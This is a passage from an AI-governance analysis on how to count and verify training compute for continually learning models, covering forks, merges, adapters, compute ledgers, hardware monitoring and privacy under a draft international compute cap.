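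The best precedent for counting the sessions is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues report that generating one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on it took only about 10^11. They would count both, because the games depended on the model's state at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different model. Cursor's sessions fit this description fairly well, since the model being trained, or a close predecessor, produced them.

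AlphaGo Zero's self-play games were generated for training, whereas Cursor runs forward passes for customers who want help with their code. It would still run them if it stopped training, so counting them as training compute adds operations that the training did not cause.

Even so, fairness between providers is a good reason to count forward passes from user sessions that are later used for training. A competitor with few customers could have its model generate 3 billion tokens in simulated coding tasks. It would perform the same forward passes purely for training, and they would count under Erben and colleagues' approach. If the regulator ignored user sessions, the provider with more customers would report a quarter less compute for the same amount of learning.

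Sessions that the provider doesn't train on should stay out of the total. If the provider trained on one token in a hundred (an assumed share) and the regulator counted the rest the way the Commission counts discarded samples, the provider would pass the post-training limit on the second day. From then on, its total would mostly depend on how many customers it had.

A simple rule would add 2N for each session token when the provider first trains on it, on top of the usual 6N. Further passes over the same token would add only the 6N. The provider would need to know how many different session tokens it had used, but wouldn't have to trace each one to a particular server. If it trained on a year-old session, it would add the compute to this year's total and leave last year's unchanged.

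This also avoids arguments about how old a session can be before it is no longer specific to the current model. Such arguments would become more common as agents took on longer tasks. Most of Cursor's interactions are short enough for the user to respond within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. In that time, the provider might have replaced the checkpoint that began the task.

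The rule would still undercount training on the model's own notes, because it would add the extra 2N only for the notes and not for the much longer conversations they came from. *Keep the Future Human* would also count the compute for those conversations, since different conversations could have led to different notes. For an agent that keeps revising the same notes, a single update could then add months of inference to the total.

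## How should learning spread over many copies be added up?

In the worked case, the updates made every five hours all changed one set of weights, so their compute could only go into one total. When copies learn separately, a regulator also has to decide which copies' training to add together. For a popular product, that choice can change the total by a factor of ten million.

### Four arrangements

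In the simplest arrangement, all the copies run the same weights. The provider pools the data they collect, trains once on it, and sends every copy the new checkpoint, as Cursor does. The total training compute is 6ND, where D is the number of training tokens from all the copies together. The provider may split the training among hundreds of machines, but 6ND already covers all of them because they contribute to the same update.

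In the second arrangement, each user or firm has a private fork that is never merged with the others, so what one fork learns stays with its user or firm.

In the third, forks learn separately for a while and the provider then merges them, usually by averaging the changes in their weights.

The fourth is federated learning, in which each user's device trains on that user's data and sends only the resulting change in weights to a central server. The server merges the changes and sends the result back for another round, without collecting the users' raw records, as *RBLA+* (2026) explains. *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (2026) considers this impractical for whole language models because it requires too much communication, so most schemes send adapters instead. For a model with 8 billion weights, a full update at two bytes per weight takes 16 gigabytes, while the smallest adapter has about 3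 million weights and takes 6 megabytes.

For accounting purposes, federated learning is repeated merging. The users' ownership of the chips makes the compute harder to check but doesn't reduce it. The Scher draft might also restrict federated learning, because it bans networking unmonitored chips into clusters larger than 16 H100s and defines chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", however slow the connection.

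### Ten million private adapters

Suppose ten million users share a frozen base model with 32 billion active parameters, and each user trains an adapter on one million tokens a year.

Training an adapter saves about a third of the arithmetic, because the frozen weights need no updates of their own. The AI company Thinking Machines gives the exact count in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. For a matrix with n rows and n columns and an adapter of rank r, full training takes 3n² multiply-and-add steps per token, and adapter training takes

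2n² + 6nr.

With n = 8,192 and r = 16, that is 67.1% of full training. Each step is two operations, so the cost is about 4.02 operations per weight, or roughly 4N per token for a model with N active parameters. One user's year of learning therefore takes

4 × (32 × 10^9) × 10^6 ≈ 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP,

and ten million users together take 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Training each adapter takes about 1/78,000 of the Scher draft's reporting limit of 10^22 FLOP. Added together, the adapters exceed the 10^24 FLOP cap on all training, even without the compute used to train the base model.

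These adapters are small, but they can hold a year of one person's text. Thinking Machines estimates that ordinary text contains around one bit of information per token, and cites earlier work that found networks can store about two bits per weight. At those rates, the 3-million-weight adapter could hold about 6 million bits, and the user's million tokens contain about 1 million. In the company's experiments, adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and even the smallest adapters matched it in reinforcement learning.

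So each user gets a model that has learned from only a million tokens of their work, even though the provider has done enough training in total to make one that has learned from all ten trillion.

### Who can afford a private fork

The case uses adapters because full private copies would be very expensive to serve. A chip could no longer read the weights from memory once and use them for many users' requests. Dwarkesh Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* estimates that a model like DeepSeek-V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to use its chips fully. An individual with a private set of full weights might need over 100 times as much computing capacity per answer. A large company whose employees and agents generate enough traffic would avoid most of that extra computing, so private weights would be more economical for large organisations than for individuals.

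Adapters are the exception, because one server can keep many of them in memory and process their users' requests in the same batch. They also need far less storage. Ten million full copies of a 32-billion-parameter model would fill at least 640 petabytes, while ten million adapters would fill 200 terabytes, assuming 20 megabytes each.

A regulator's work will be easier if only large organisations can afford full private forks, because there will be relatively few of these forks and they will be the ones most likely to reach a limit. A firm with 100,000 employees who each produce a million tokens a year would use 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP to train all the weights of its fork on that text, enough to require a report under the Scher draft.

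### The inheritance principle

Existing laws and drafts leave a gap for models that fork or merge. One proposal that would fill it is an inheritance principle. Under this principle, a model's total is the compute used for every update whose effects are present in its weights, with the common ancestor's compute counted only once.

Take a small family tree. Base model A has two forks, F₁ and F₂, which the provider later merges into M. If T is a model's total, u₁ and u₂ are the compute of the forks' own updates, and m is the compute of merging, then

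T(F₁) = T(A) + u₁

T(F₂) = T(A) + u₂

T(M) = T(A) + u₁ + u₂ + m.

Each u includes all the training compute that the accrual rule has counted by the time of the merge. A fork's total leaves out its sibling's training because nothing the sibling learned has reached the fork's weights.

Suppose training A took 7 × 10^23 FLOP, and the two forks' updates took 2 × 10^22 and 5 × 10^22. The merged model's total is 7.7 × 10^23, since m is negligible. Adding the two forks' totals would give 1.47 × 10^24, which is over the cap only because it counts A twice. With ten million forks, the same method would count A ten million times.

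The provider would keep a list of updates for each model. When two models merge, their lists are combined, with each update listed only once. If the provider merged F₁ into M a second time, M's total would rise only by the compute used for any training F₁ had received since the first merge.

Parts of this principle are already in use. For example, the European Commission's rule is that a merged model's compute includes the compute of its parts. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the group fills in its model database, includes the training of any base model used as a component and records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre calculates a fine-tuned model's total by adding the compute for fine-tuning and preparing the data to its parent's total. Each computation that could have changed the result appears only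 once in his total, so a shared ancestor would also count once.

### Other ways to add up the copies

A regulator could instead add up every copy's training, count only the copy with the most training, or attribute all the training to the company that operates the service. The table applies each rule to the ten million adapters and excludes the base model's training.

| Rule | Total while the forks stay private (FLOP) | Total if all the forks merge (FLOP) | Main weakness |
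|---|---|---|---|
| Sum all copies | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | Depends on the number of customers |
| Count only the largest | 1.3 × 10^17 | 1.3 × 10^17 | Hides training that a provider splits among forks |
| Charge the operator | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24, or almost nothing if another company does the merging | Misses merges of other companies' forks |
| Inheritance principle | 1.3 × 10^17 for each fork | 1.3 × 10^24 | Counts lessons that the merge destroys |

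Summing all copies would end this service after about 285 days, or on day 29 if the base model predates the agreement and the post-training limit applies. A provider with a thousandth of the customers could give each customer the same training for decades. The rule would therefore restrict popular products regardless of what their models had learned.

There is still a good reason to know the sum, because merging takes almost no compute. Averaging ten million adapters with ten million weights each takes about 10^14 additions, less than a thousandth of what it took to train one user's adapter. A provider that holds all the forks could raise the training compute behind a single model from 1.3 × 10^17 to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP almost at once. Averaging involves no search or learning, so it might not qualify as a training run under the Scher draft. A cap based on inheritance would have to require approval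 before any merge that takes a model past a limit, because checking afterwards would be too late.

Counting only the largest copy is the easiest rule to evade. A developer could split a forbidden training run across a thousand copies, train each on a thousandth of the data, and average the results.

Counting training compute against the operator works well for reporting, since the operator knows how much training it performs. It works badly for a cap when models move between companies. Suppose the post-training limit is 10^23 FLOP, and ten companies each train a fork of the same older public model with 9 × 10^22 FLOP. An eleventh company downloads all ten forks and merges them. It has done no training itself, but its model includes 9 × 10^23 FLOP of post-training, nine times the limit.

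Responsibility for the paperwork can still be assigned separately for the original model and each version derived from it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has documentation and copyright duties only for the compute and data it added, unless the model poses systemic risk, in which case the full duties apply. A similar division would suit private forks. Each fork's total would be counted separately against the cap, and the operator would report the sum.

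### Do merged models gain the abilities of their parts?

Under the inheritance principle, a merged model's training compute includes the compute for everything its forks learned. How fair that is depends on how much of the learning survives the merge, and recent experiments have produced widely different results.

The most favourable results come from Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They trained specialists in nine subjects, such as algebra, chemistry and coding, from the same base model. They then merged them in many combinations, using base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, for a total of 10,866 merged models. The average prediction error L followed a simple curve:

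L = L∞ + A / (k + b)

k is the number of specialists in the merge, L∞ is the error that remains however many there are, and A and b are fitted constants. Six specialists were enough for 90% of the improvement from all nine. The merged models performed nearly as well as a single model trained on all the subjects together, and merging took a negligible amount of chip time. On ordinary benchmarks, the gains levelled off at around three specialists.

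If the forks all used the same amount of training, merging nine instead of six would raise the inherited update compute by half for the last tenth of the gain. Nobody has tested the curve on anything like ten million forks, but simple arithmetic suggests that averaging that many would keep mostly what users had in common. Averaging k forks preserves a change they all share but shrinks a change found in only one of them to 1/k of its size, so something learned from a single user would shrink to a ten-millionth.

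*The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing this. The researchers collected 958 user-published adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and tried to use them on 62 tasks.

| Model | Average accuracy on 62 tasks |
|---|---|
| Base model | 46.7% |
| Plain average of all 958 adapters | 49.5% |
| New adapter trained on 100 examples of the task | 65.7% |
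| New adapter merged with 30 published ones, with tuned proportions | 67.5% |
| New adapter merged with 30 adapters of random numbers, with tuned proportions | 67.2% |

In the last two rows, random numbers helped almost as much as other people's training, so most of that small gain probably came from the merging procedure. Adapters did help each other when Liu and colleagues trained them on closely related tasks in a consistent way. A provider's own forks would share a training method, which should make them easier to merge than adapters from strangers, but their users might have little in common.

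Other work on independently made models is more encouraging. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) merged fine-tuned checkpoints from four model families, twelve per base model, and tested the merged models on sixteen benchmarks. One simple method, Task Arithmetic, takes the difference between each checkpoint and the base and adds a scaled combination of these differences back to the base. It reliably produced models that beat the base and every checkpoint in the merge. More elaborate methods produced no gains.

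The same simple method can also fail badly. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, found that 7 of 22 merges performed far below the base model. In one, they combined a maths specialist that scored 84.4% on a set of school maths problems with a coding specialist that scored 81.8%, and the merged model scored 22.0%.

They trace such failures to interference, which they measure for each weight as

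interference = average of the squared changes − square of the average change.

If one fork raises a weight by 3 units and the other lowers it by 1, the average of the squared changes is 5, while the square of the average change is 1. By this measure, averaging has removed four-fifths of the change. Lee and colleagues used this quantity to predict the outcomes of 14 further merges and got 12 right. They also devised a repair that discards small, conflicting changes. The repaired model's school maths score returned to 81.4%, but it scored 30.2% on harder maths problems, compared with 53.6% for the maths specialist.

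Training specialist models for longer can make the model merged from them less accurate. In image-recognition experiments, *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) compared specialists trained for 256 steps with specialists trained for 2,048. The longer training made the specialists 1.6 points more accurate, but the merged models were about 3 points less accurate with three common merging methods. At the same batch size, adding up the specialists' update compute would give the less accurate merged model a total eight times as large.

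How much learning survives a merge also varies from fork to fork. *Will it Merge?* (2026) found that some adapters keep their knowledge far better than others, and linked the difference to what the base model already knew. *Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy for Dense Expert Merging* (2026) also found large losses that differed between subjects. Developers can reduce such losses by training specialists to avoid interference before merging them. In *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026), this training raised the share of correct instruction-following answers preserved by one merging method from 25.7% to 78.7%. That was among the largest gains, and the share fell in 4 of 25 comparisons.

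In federated learning, servers often average the two matrices of users' adapters, A and B, separately, which doesn't give the average of their products. For example, suppose one user's adapter has A = B = 1 and another's has A = B = −1. Both products are 1, so the two adapters change the model in the same way. But the averages of A and B are both 0, so the merged adapter doesn't change the model at all. According to *CFLoRA* (2026), the error builds up over rounds and grows as users' data become more different. One remedy, described in *RBLA+*, is to hold one matrix fixed at the same value for all users and train only the other.

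Dwarkesh Patel suggests that pooling forks may be harder than updating one user's weights, but expects developers to solve the problem eventually. The experiments support the first claim, and the repairs make the second plausible. For now, an inherited total is best treated as an upper bound on how much fork training a merged model could have benefited from. A cautious regulator could reasonably limit this total, but two merged models with the same total may have very different abilities.

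### Hard cases

**Lessons that cancel out.** A regulator should be slow to exclude the forks' training from the count just because the merged model scores worse than its base. The provider might argue that the weights no longer carry the effects of that training, but a bad score on one test doesn't prove this, and cancellation can be reversible. For example, anyone who has the base model and one fork can recover the other fork from a plain average of the two by subtraction. The safer default is to count every fork in the merge. This seldom hurts an honest provider, which would normally discard a ruined merge and go back to the forks, whose own totals haven't changed.

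Suppose the provider merges only a thousand of its ten million adapters. The merged model's training compute then includes the 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP used to train those thousand. The other adapters don't count because their weights contributed nothing to the merged model. This count works if the provider picks the thousand at random, or picks users in one profession.

Leaving out the rejected forks works less well if the provider tests all ten million and keeps the best, because the rejected forks helped to find the winners. *Keep the Future Human* would leave out trials that developers discard on the basis of human judgement. That exception would be easy to exploit, because a person could approve a list that software had drawn up. A better test is why the forks were trained. If customers wanted them for their own work, the rejected ones can be left out of the count. If the provider trained them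 as candidates, or repeatedly forks its model, merges the best ones and starts again from the result, the whole process is a search for better weights and all of its compute should count.

**Forks used together without merging.** Liu and colleagues also tested a method called Arrow, which keeps adapters separate and selects the most relevant one for each token at every layer. A provider could use a similar method to let every customer use ten million adapters without averaging them. The sensible approach is to treat all the adapters that can contribute to a single answer as one set of weights and add up their training compute. So far, this rule would apply to a fairly weak product, since Arrow scored 47.1% with 30 published adapters, hardly better than the base model.

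Suppose the provider collects 1,000 tokens of output from each fork and adds these 10 billion tokens to the training data of a new model of the same size. Generating the tokens takes 6.4 × 10^20 FLOP and training on them takes 1.9 × 10^21, which together make up about a quarter of the reporting limit. The forks' own training took 500 times as much. The new model acquires some of what the forks learned, even though it receives none of their weights.

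If the outputs are private, the European Commission would count the compute used to generate them and to train the new model, but not the compute used to train the forks. Keep the Future Human would count all three. That rule would be too strict for a cap, because it would ban a tiny model trained on a few thousand answers from a frontier model, however little it could do, for inheriting more than 10^24 FLOP. The Commission's rule is too lenient, since a provider could transfer what ten million forks had learned to a new model and leave nearly all of the forks' compute uncounted. A compromise would be to apply the cap only to the generation and the new training, but record the teachers' compute separately and use it to decide which new models inspectors should examine.

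## How could the count be measured and checked?

A regulator can add up the compute used in updates only if it has a reliable figure for each one. The provider can calculate that figure easily, but it is harder for outsiders because the same chips may both train and serve the model. Most of the checks researchers have tested are also designed to confirm that no training took place, rather than to measure how much did.

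### Tokens and chip-hours

A provider can estimate its training compute in two ways. It can multiply 6 by the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens, or it can start from the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Peak speed comes from the chip's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that speed that training achieves, typically 20% to 60% according to Erben and colleagues. They report that the two methods usually agree, and differ by at most a factor of two even when outsiders guess some of the inputs. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the European Commission offers providers both methods. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulators because it reveals less about a model's design and data. They would still ask for both figures and treat a more than tenfold gap between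 them as evidence of non-compliance.

A factor-of-two error matters more under a cap. In the worked case, the provider trains on 3 billion tokens every five hours and passes the Scher draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP on day 37. If that estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the provider could pass the limit anywhere from day 19 to day 73.

The two methods diverge much further when the same chips both train the model and serve users. At 40% utilisation (an assumed figure), an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so one training cycle takes about 400 chip-hours. The training cycles together occupy the equivalent of 81 chips full-time. In a fleet of 2,000 chips (also assumed) where any chip may do either job, a regulator who counted all chip-hours as training would get 25 times the true figure, and the provider would appear to pass the limit on the second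 day. If the provider secretly doubled its training, the fleet's total work would rise by only about 4%, which would be too small to detect given the uncertainty about utilisation.

Better logs wouldn't solve this because, as Erben and colleagues point out, current tools can't measure how much of a chip each process uses when several run at once. The count is also complicated by number formats, since a chip may train with 16-bit numbers and serve with 8-bit ones, at about twice the peak speed. Erben and colleagues suggest assuming the smaller format, which overstates the total, or giving the counted work its own chips, which may slow communication. Separate chips look like the better choice for a model that keeps learning, because the hours logged by chips used only for training can be compared directly with the token count.

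### Checking that chips only run inference

Many proposals verify the simpler claim that a group of chips runs existing models and trains nothing. Under an agreement like the Scher draft, most chips would do only that, and governments would mainly want to know that nobody was training a large new model. A yes-or-no answer doesn't require the operator to reveal its weights or data. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes checks that allow inference on existing models and rule out large-scale training. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification tools, also lists "Only inference, not training" first among the example claims in its 2026 post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

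Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, and verifiers confirm as much of it as they can. The operator then shows that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. This works well when the forbidden run is enormous. In the worked case, however, 10^23 FLOP takes only about 70,000 chip-hours, and the fleet of 2,000 chips provides 48,000 a day. Even if verifiers accounted for 95% of those hours, the other 5% could reach the limit in about a month.

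Another approach is to look for physical signs of training. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power supply of a single NVIDIA H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Software that analysed the recordings distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was a drop in power when the chip changes the weights. The chip draws less power during this step than during the calculations before it because moving data in and out of memory limits the step's speed.

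A probe on every chip could turn this yes-or-no test into a rough measure of training, because the regulator could add up the hours each chip spent on it. The readings would first have to become more accurate. If 3% were wrong, the regulator would misjudge about 60 of the 2,000 chips at any moment, while only 81 are training. Repeated readings would average out random errors but not systematic ones. Gargiulo and Kulp also found that training was hardest to recognise when it consisted of small adapter updates mixed in with serving. In their experiments the mixing was meant to disguise the training, but a provider that openly trains adapters for its customers might produce a similar pattern.

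### Limiting the traffic between chips

When many chips train one model together, each group of chips works on different text and calculates its own adjustments to the weights. The groups must combine these adjustments before the next step. Groups used only to answer users have no adjustments to combine, so a limit on the traffic between groups should block large training runs without affecting inference.

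*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the data rates needed to train and serve DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. One set of adjustments to those weights takes up about 1.3 terabytes, so training needs roughly 10^11 bytes per second. A group of 72 chips serving the model needs around 10^6 bytes per second for incoming and outgoing text.

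They tested the idea on two connected computers, or nodes, with two A100 chips each. An average of about 1 GB per second passed between the nodes during training, compared with about 10 kB per second during inference, 100,000 times less. They suggest a limit of 1 MB per second, which would make the forbidden training runs impractically slow. Text, image and video generation all stayed below it, although image generation peaked at about 700 kB per second.

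Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that the method is promising but acknowledge its weaknesses. They tested it on four chips with small models, which is far below the scale of a commercial data centre. Their monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, so a dishonest operator could easily have falsified the readings, and it didn't cover every connection. They did not test reinforcement learning or adapters, which may need much less traffic than pre-training. A limit on traffic between groups also can't stop training that happens entirely within one group. More generally, any check based on network traffic becomes weaker as training methods improve at working with little communication.

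### Why learning in deployment strains the limit

An honest provider of a model that keeps learning could run into most of these weaknesses by accident. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. The 81 chips in the worked case would fit in such a group, so the provider could do all its training there, about 10^24 FLOP a year, without sending any adjustments outside the group.

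The limit of 1 MB per second would stop the provider from deploying its regular updates, but it would hardly slow down a customer's adapter. A model the size of Composer 2.5 has about a trillion weights, or about a terabyte at one byte per weight (an assumed format). Sending them to one group of serving chips would take 12 days, and the provider has a new version every five hours. A 20-megabyte adapter would arrive in 20 seconds.

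Ordinary inference has a milder form of this problem, because an operator has to load the model before serving it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest either exempting rare bursts of traffic or sending the weights through a server that the verifier trusts, which checks them and passes them on. The trusted server suits a continually learning model better, because nearly five deliveries a day are too frequent for an exemption meant for rare bursts. The regulator could also count there, since every full checkpoint has to pass through that server.

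This suggests dividing the fleet. Most chips would serve users behind a traffic limit and receive new weights only through the trusted server. A declared training group would produce those weights, and the regulator would measure its chip-hours.

The division doesn't work for test-time training, where the weights change on the serving chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that as adaptation methods become more powerful, the line between training and inference may stop being reliable for governance, and that the physical signs of the two may become harder to tell apart.

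### An update ledger

Once a provider openly trains its deployed model, verifiers need to check that the amount of training matches what the provider declared. A ledger of updates could support the provider's claim. The design below combines parts of published proposals, but nobody has published the whole design.

1. **Fingerprint the weights.** The provider puts each checkpoint through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing even one weight gives a different string, and nobody can work out the weights from it.
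2. **Sign an entry for every change.** The entry contains the new fingerprint, the fingerprint of the parent checkpoint (or parents, after a merge), the number of tokens, the FLOP, the chip-hours and a hash of the training data. The provider sends it to the regulator before deploying the checkpoint and can't alter it later.
3. **Compare the FLOP with the chip-hours.** In the worked case, an entry of 5.8 × 10^20 FLOP should come with about 400 chip-hours from the declared training group.
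4. **Re-run a random sample.** After receiving the entry, the regulator picks short segments of the training at random. It starts from the saved weights, trains on the recorded data and compares the result with the provider's.
5. **Check the served weights.** The regulator tests serving chips at random to confirm that the weights in their memory match the latest entry.

Each step would catch a different kind of false report. If the provider declared 3 billion tokens but trained on 30 billion, a re-run with the declared data would end at different weights. If it left out an update, the next entry would have a parent that isn't in the ledger. If it deployed a checkpoint without an entry, the served weights wouldn't match any entry in the ledger. A secret model that never reaches users would escape these checks, and only unexplained chip-hours could expose it.

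Researchers first proposed re-running training segments for other purposes, such as letting developers prove that a model is theirs ("proof-of-learning"). *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, applied the idea to rules on large training runs and proposed that developers save a "training transcript" with the data, the settings and regular snapshots of the weights. Two honest runs of the same segment can differ slightly because of rounding, so *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) accepts a result within a set distance of the reported weights. Learning from real users may be easier to re-run than learning in a simulator, because the sessions already exist and the regulator only has to repeat the update, not the conversations behind it.

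Harack, Trager and colleagues describe the closest published proposals to the ledger in an appendix in *Verification for International AI Governance*. One is a registry that records each model's fingerprint and its total training compute, including that of earlier models used to make it. Another is for chips to keep a list of every model loaded into their memory. For the fifth step, they suggest sending a chip a random question that it can answer within about 50 milliseconds only if it already holds the right weights. Loading those weights would take seconds, so the delay would reveal that the chip didn't already hold them. Nobody has yet designed a suitable question.

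Harack and colleagues discuss the "software update problem" with AI-enabled weapons, which is that a country can change a device's software after inspectors have approved it. Such changes are routine for a model that learns continually, so the regulator would have to repeat the fifth step after every update. With test-time training, the weights might not match the ledger even during a legitimate session. The regulator would have to estimate the compute from the number of tokens processed and check that the model returned to its recorded weights after the session.

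A ledger would also help with advance notice, because its recent entries would show how fast the total was growing. Erben and colleagues suggest that the provider of a continuously trained model should notify the regulator when it commits to a training programme that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period.

By late 2026, researchers had built some of these parts separately. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) designed the most complete prototype, described in *SciCheck*, for checking scientific results. Amodo is building a system that re-runs declared work on a rack of H200s, using devices that record the network traffic. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded team attacks verification methods and publishes the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses the need for a record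 of everything that enters and leaves a cluster, but doesn't examine whether the declared work is allowed.

| Part of the ledger | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fingerprints of checkpoints | Prototype by Nguyen and colleagues for very small models |
| Signed entries with parent, tokens and FLOP | Proposal; the nearest version is Harack and colleagues' model registry |
| Comparison with chip-hours | Usable for dedicated training chips; Gargiulo and Kulp separated training from inference on one H200 |
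| Re-running a random sample | Prototype by Nguyen and colleagues for very small models; pilot under construction at Amodo |
| Checking served weights | Simple versions available on some chips; secure versions still need research |

### The cost of re-running updates

Repeating all the training would cost as much as the training itself, so the ledger depends on sampling. Nguyen and colleagues give the chance of catching a provider that has made up part of its record:

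probability of detection ≥ 1 − (1 − s)^k

Here s is the share of segments that are false and k is the number the regulator re-runs. If 1% of the segments are false, 459 re-runs give a 99% chance of finding at least one. If 10% are false, 44 are enough. The number of re-runs needed doesn't depend on the total number of segments, so dividing the training into shorter segments reduces the compute needed for checking.

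If the provider in the worked case divides each five-hour cycle into 100 segments, a year has 175,200 segments. Re-running 459 of them takes 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 0.26% of the year's training. Storage is more of a burden because the regulator needs the starting weights of each chosen segment, and saving a terabyte 100 times per cycle would fill 100 terabytes every five hours.

Nguyen and colleagues reduce the storage needed by having the developer combine the hashes of a batch of checkpoints into one and record it. A random draw picks the segments to check only after that hash is recorded, and the developer can then delete the rest. In their tests this cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. A fixed quota of 459 draws would be a mistake here, because once the quota ran out, the provider would know that nobody would check the remaining months. Giving every segment the same small chance of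 selection avoids this.

The 99% figure warrants caution. The formula covers only segments that are wholly invented, and it assumes that the provider can't predict which segments will be drawn. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers produced false training logs that passed similar checks and took less compute than honest training. Their own models had only 100,000 to 500,000 weights, millions of times fewer than Composer 2.5. Their full procedure also requires the verifier to train a reference model, which brings the total compute to between 1.5 and 2.3 times that of one retraining. A regulator could hardly afford that for a large model, so only the sampling is likely to be practical at that scale.

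It also matters who owns the computers that do the re-running. A provider won't readily give its weights to a foreign government, which in turn won't trust results from the provider's machines. Scher and Thiergart propose a data centre that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". Harack and colleagues judge that countries couldn't verify rules about data-centre computation today, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

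### Protecting users' data

For training runs above 10^22 FLOP, the Scher draft gives the coalition's technical staff supervised access to all the training data. Under its safeguards, the system logs each access, and inspectors may not take data or storage devices away. This access would probably be harder to accept in the worked case than for a collection of web pages, because the provider trains on its customers' sessions and many customers would object to foreign inspectors reading their code.

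Sampling reduces the amount of data the provider has to disclose. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes that the developer commit to all its data with hashes and disclose only the part that the verifier checks. The verifier can use the hashes to confirm that the developer hasn't swapped the data since, and they reveal nothing about the rest. With the sampling above, the provider would disclose 0.26% of the year's text, which is still about 14 billion tokens of other people's work. The re-run should therefore take place inside the trusted data centre, and only the result should leave it.

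Checking soon after each update would also help with deletion. Once the provider deletes a conversation at a customer's request, nobody can re-run the training that used it. If the regulator draws its sample within hours of each update, the provider can then immediately delete the sessions outside the sample and keep only their hashes.

Measurements of power and network traffic intrude much less on privacy, because they don't involve the content. But they can't show which data the provider trained on or confirm a token count, so they can supplement the re-runs but not replace them.

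### Small and private hardware

For any of this to work, the regulator must know where the chips are. The Scher draft requires countries to keep any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s in a declared facility, and to update the register of these clusters every 90 days. Smaller clusters may stay outside the system. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold partly because 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, assuming 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation.

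The 16-H100 line works fairly well against a single large run because two years is a long time to wait for a model. It works less well against continual learning, because the owner can use the model throughout training. At the same speed, 16 H100s would also reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP much sooner, in 73 days, so the owner of an older open-weight model could quickly break the ban on hardware that nobody monitors. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100s as a possible stricter line, which would extend the time to about five months.

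Personal devices would be even harder to monitor. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, does not cover consumer graphics chips or ordinary processors. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 post from the institute behind the Scher draft, most of this hardware is not yet powerful enough to need monitoring, though governments will have to revisit this as algorithms improve. A year of training for one user's adapter, on a million tokens, would take a single H100 about five and a half minutes. A home computer a tenth as fast would need about an hour, if it could hold the model. No register could track training this small, and there is little reason to try while the adapter stays private.

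The count matters again when a provider merges such adapters or forks into a model that it serves from a declared facility. The new ledger entry has to include the parents' training compute, which the regulator cannot confirm. One solution is to assume the most that the hardware could have done. A cluster just under the line can perform about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP a day, so a fork that left its parent 30 days ago could have added at most 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP. An owner who kept a ledger, or who could show that the training took place on a phone, would get a lower figure. The assumption fails if the owner secretly used several clusters, and the regulator would then have to rely on chip sales records, intelligence and whistleblowers.

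## Should recurring updates count at all?

A regulator that can measure updates still has to decide whether to count them towards the cap. Exempting them gives developers a reason to release models early, but counting them all towards a fixed total eventually forces every model that keeps learning to stop. Several compromises would count only some updates, and how well each works depends heavily on how strict the cap is.

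### The case for counting updates

One reason to count updates is that they can give a model dangerous abilities after its safety tests. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, the law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2025) suggests that a pharmaceutical company or university laboratory might use a model in ways that slowly and unintentionally make it better at helping to build a biological weapon. A small amount of the right data could be enough. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which specialised datasets improved performance as much as multiplying pre-training compute by 1,000.

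But if a little data can have such a large effect, the update would be far too small to reach a compute limit. The danger is therefore a better reason to test updated models than to count their FLOP. The danger is also still hypothetical for learning from ordinary use, and Wilf-Townsend acknowledges that such learning may be little more than a better memory.

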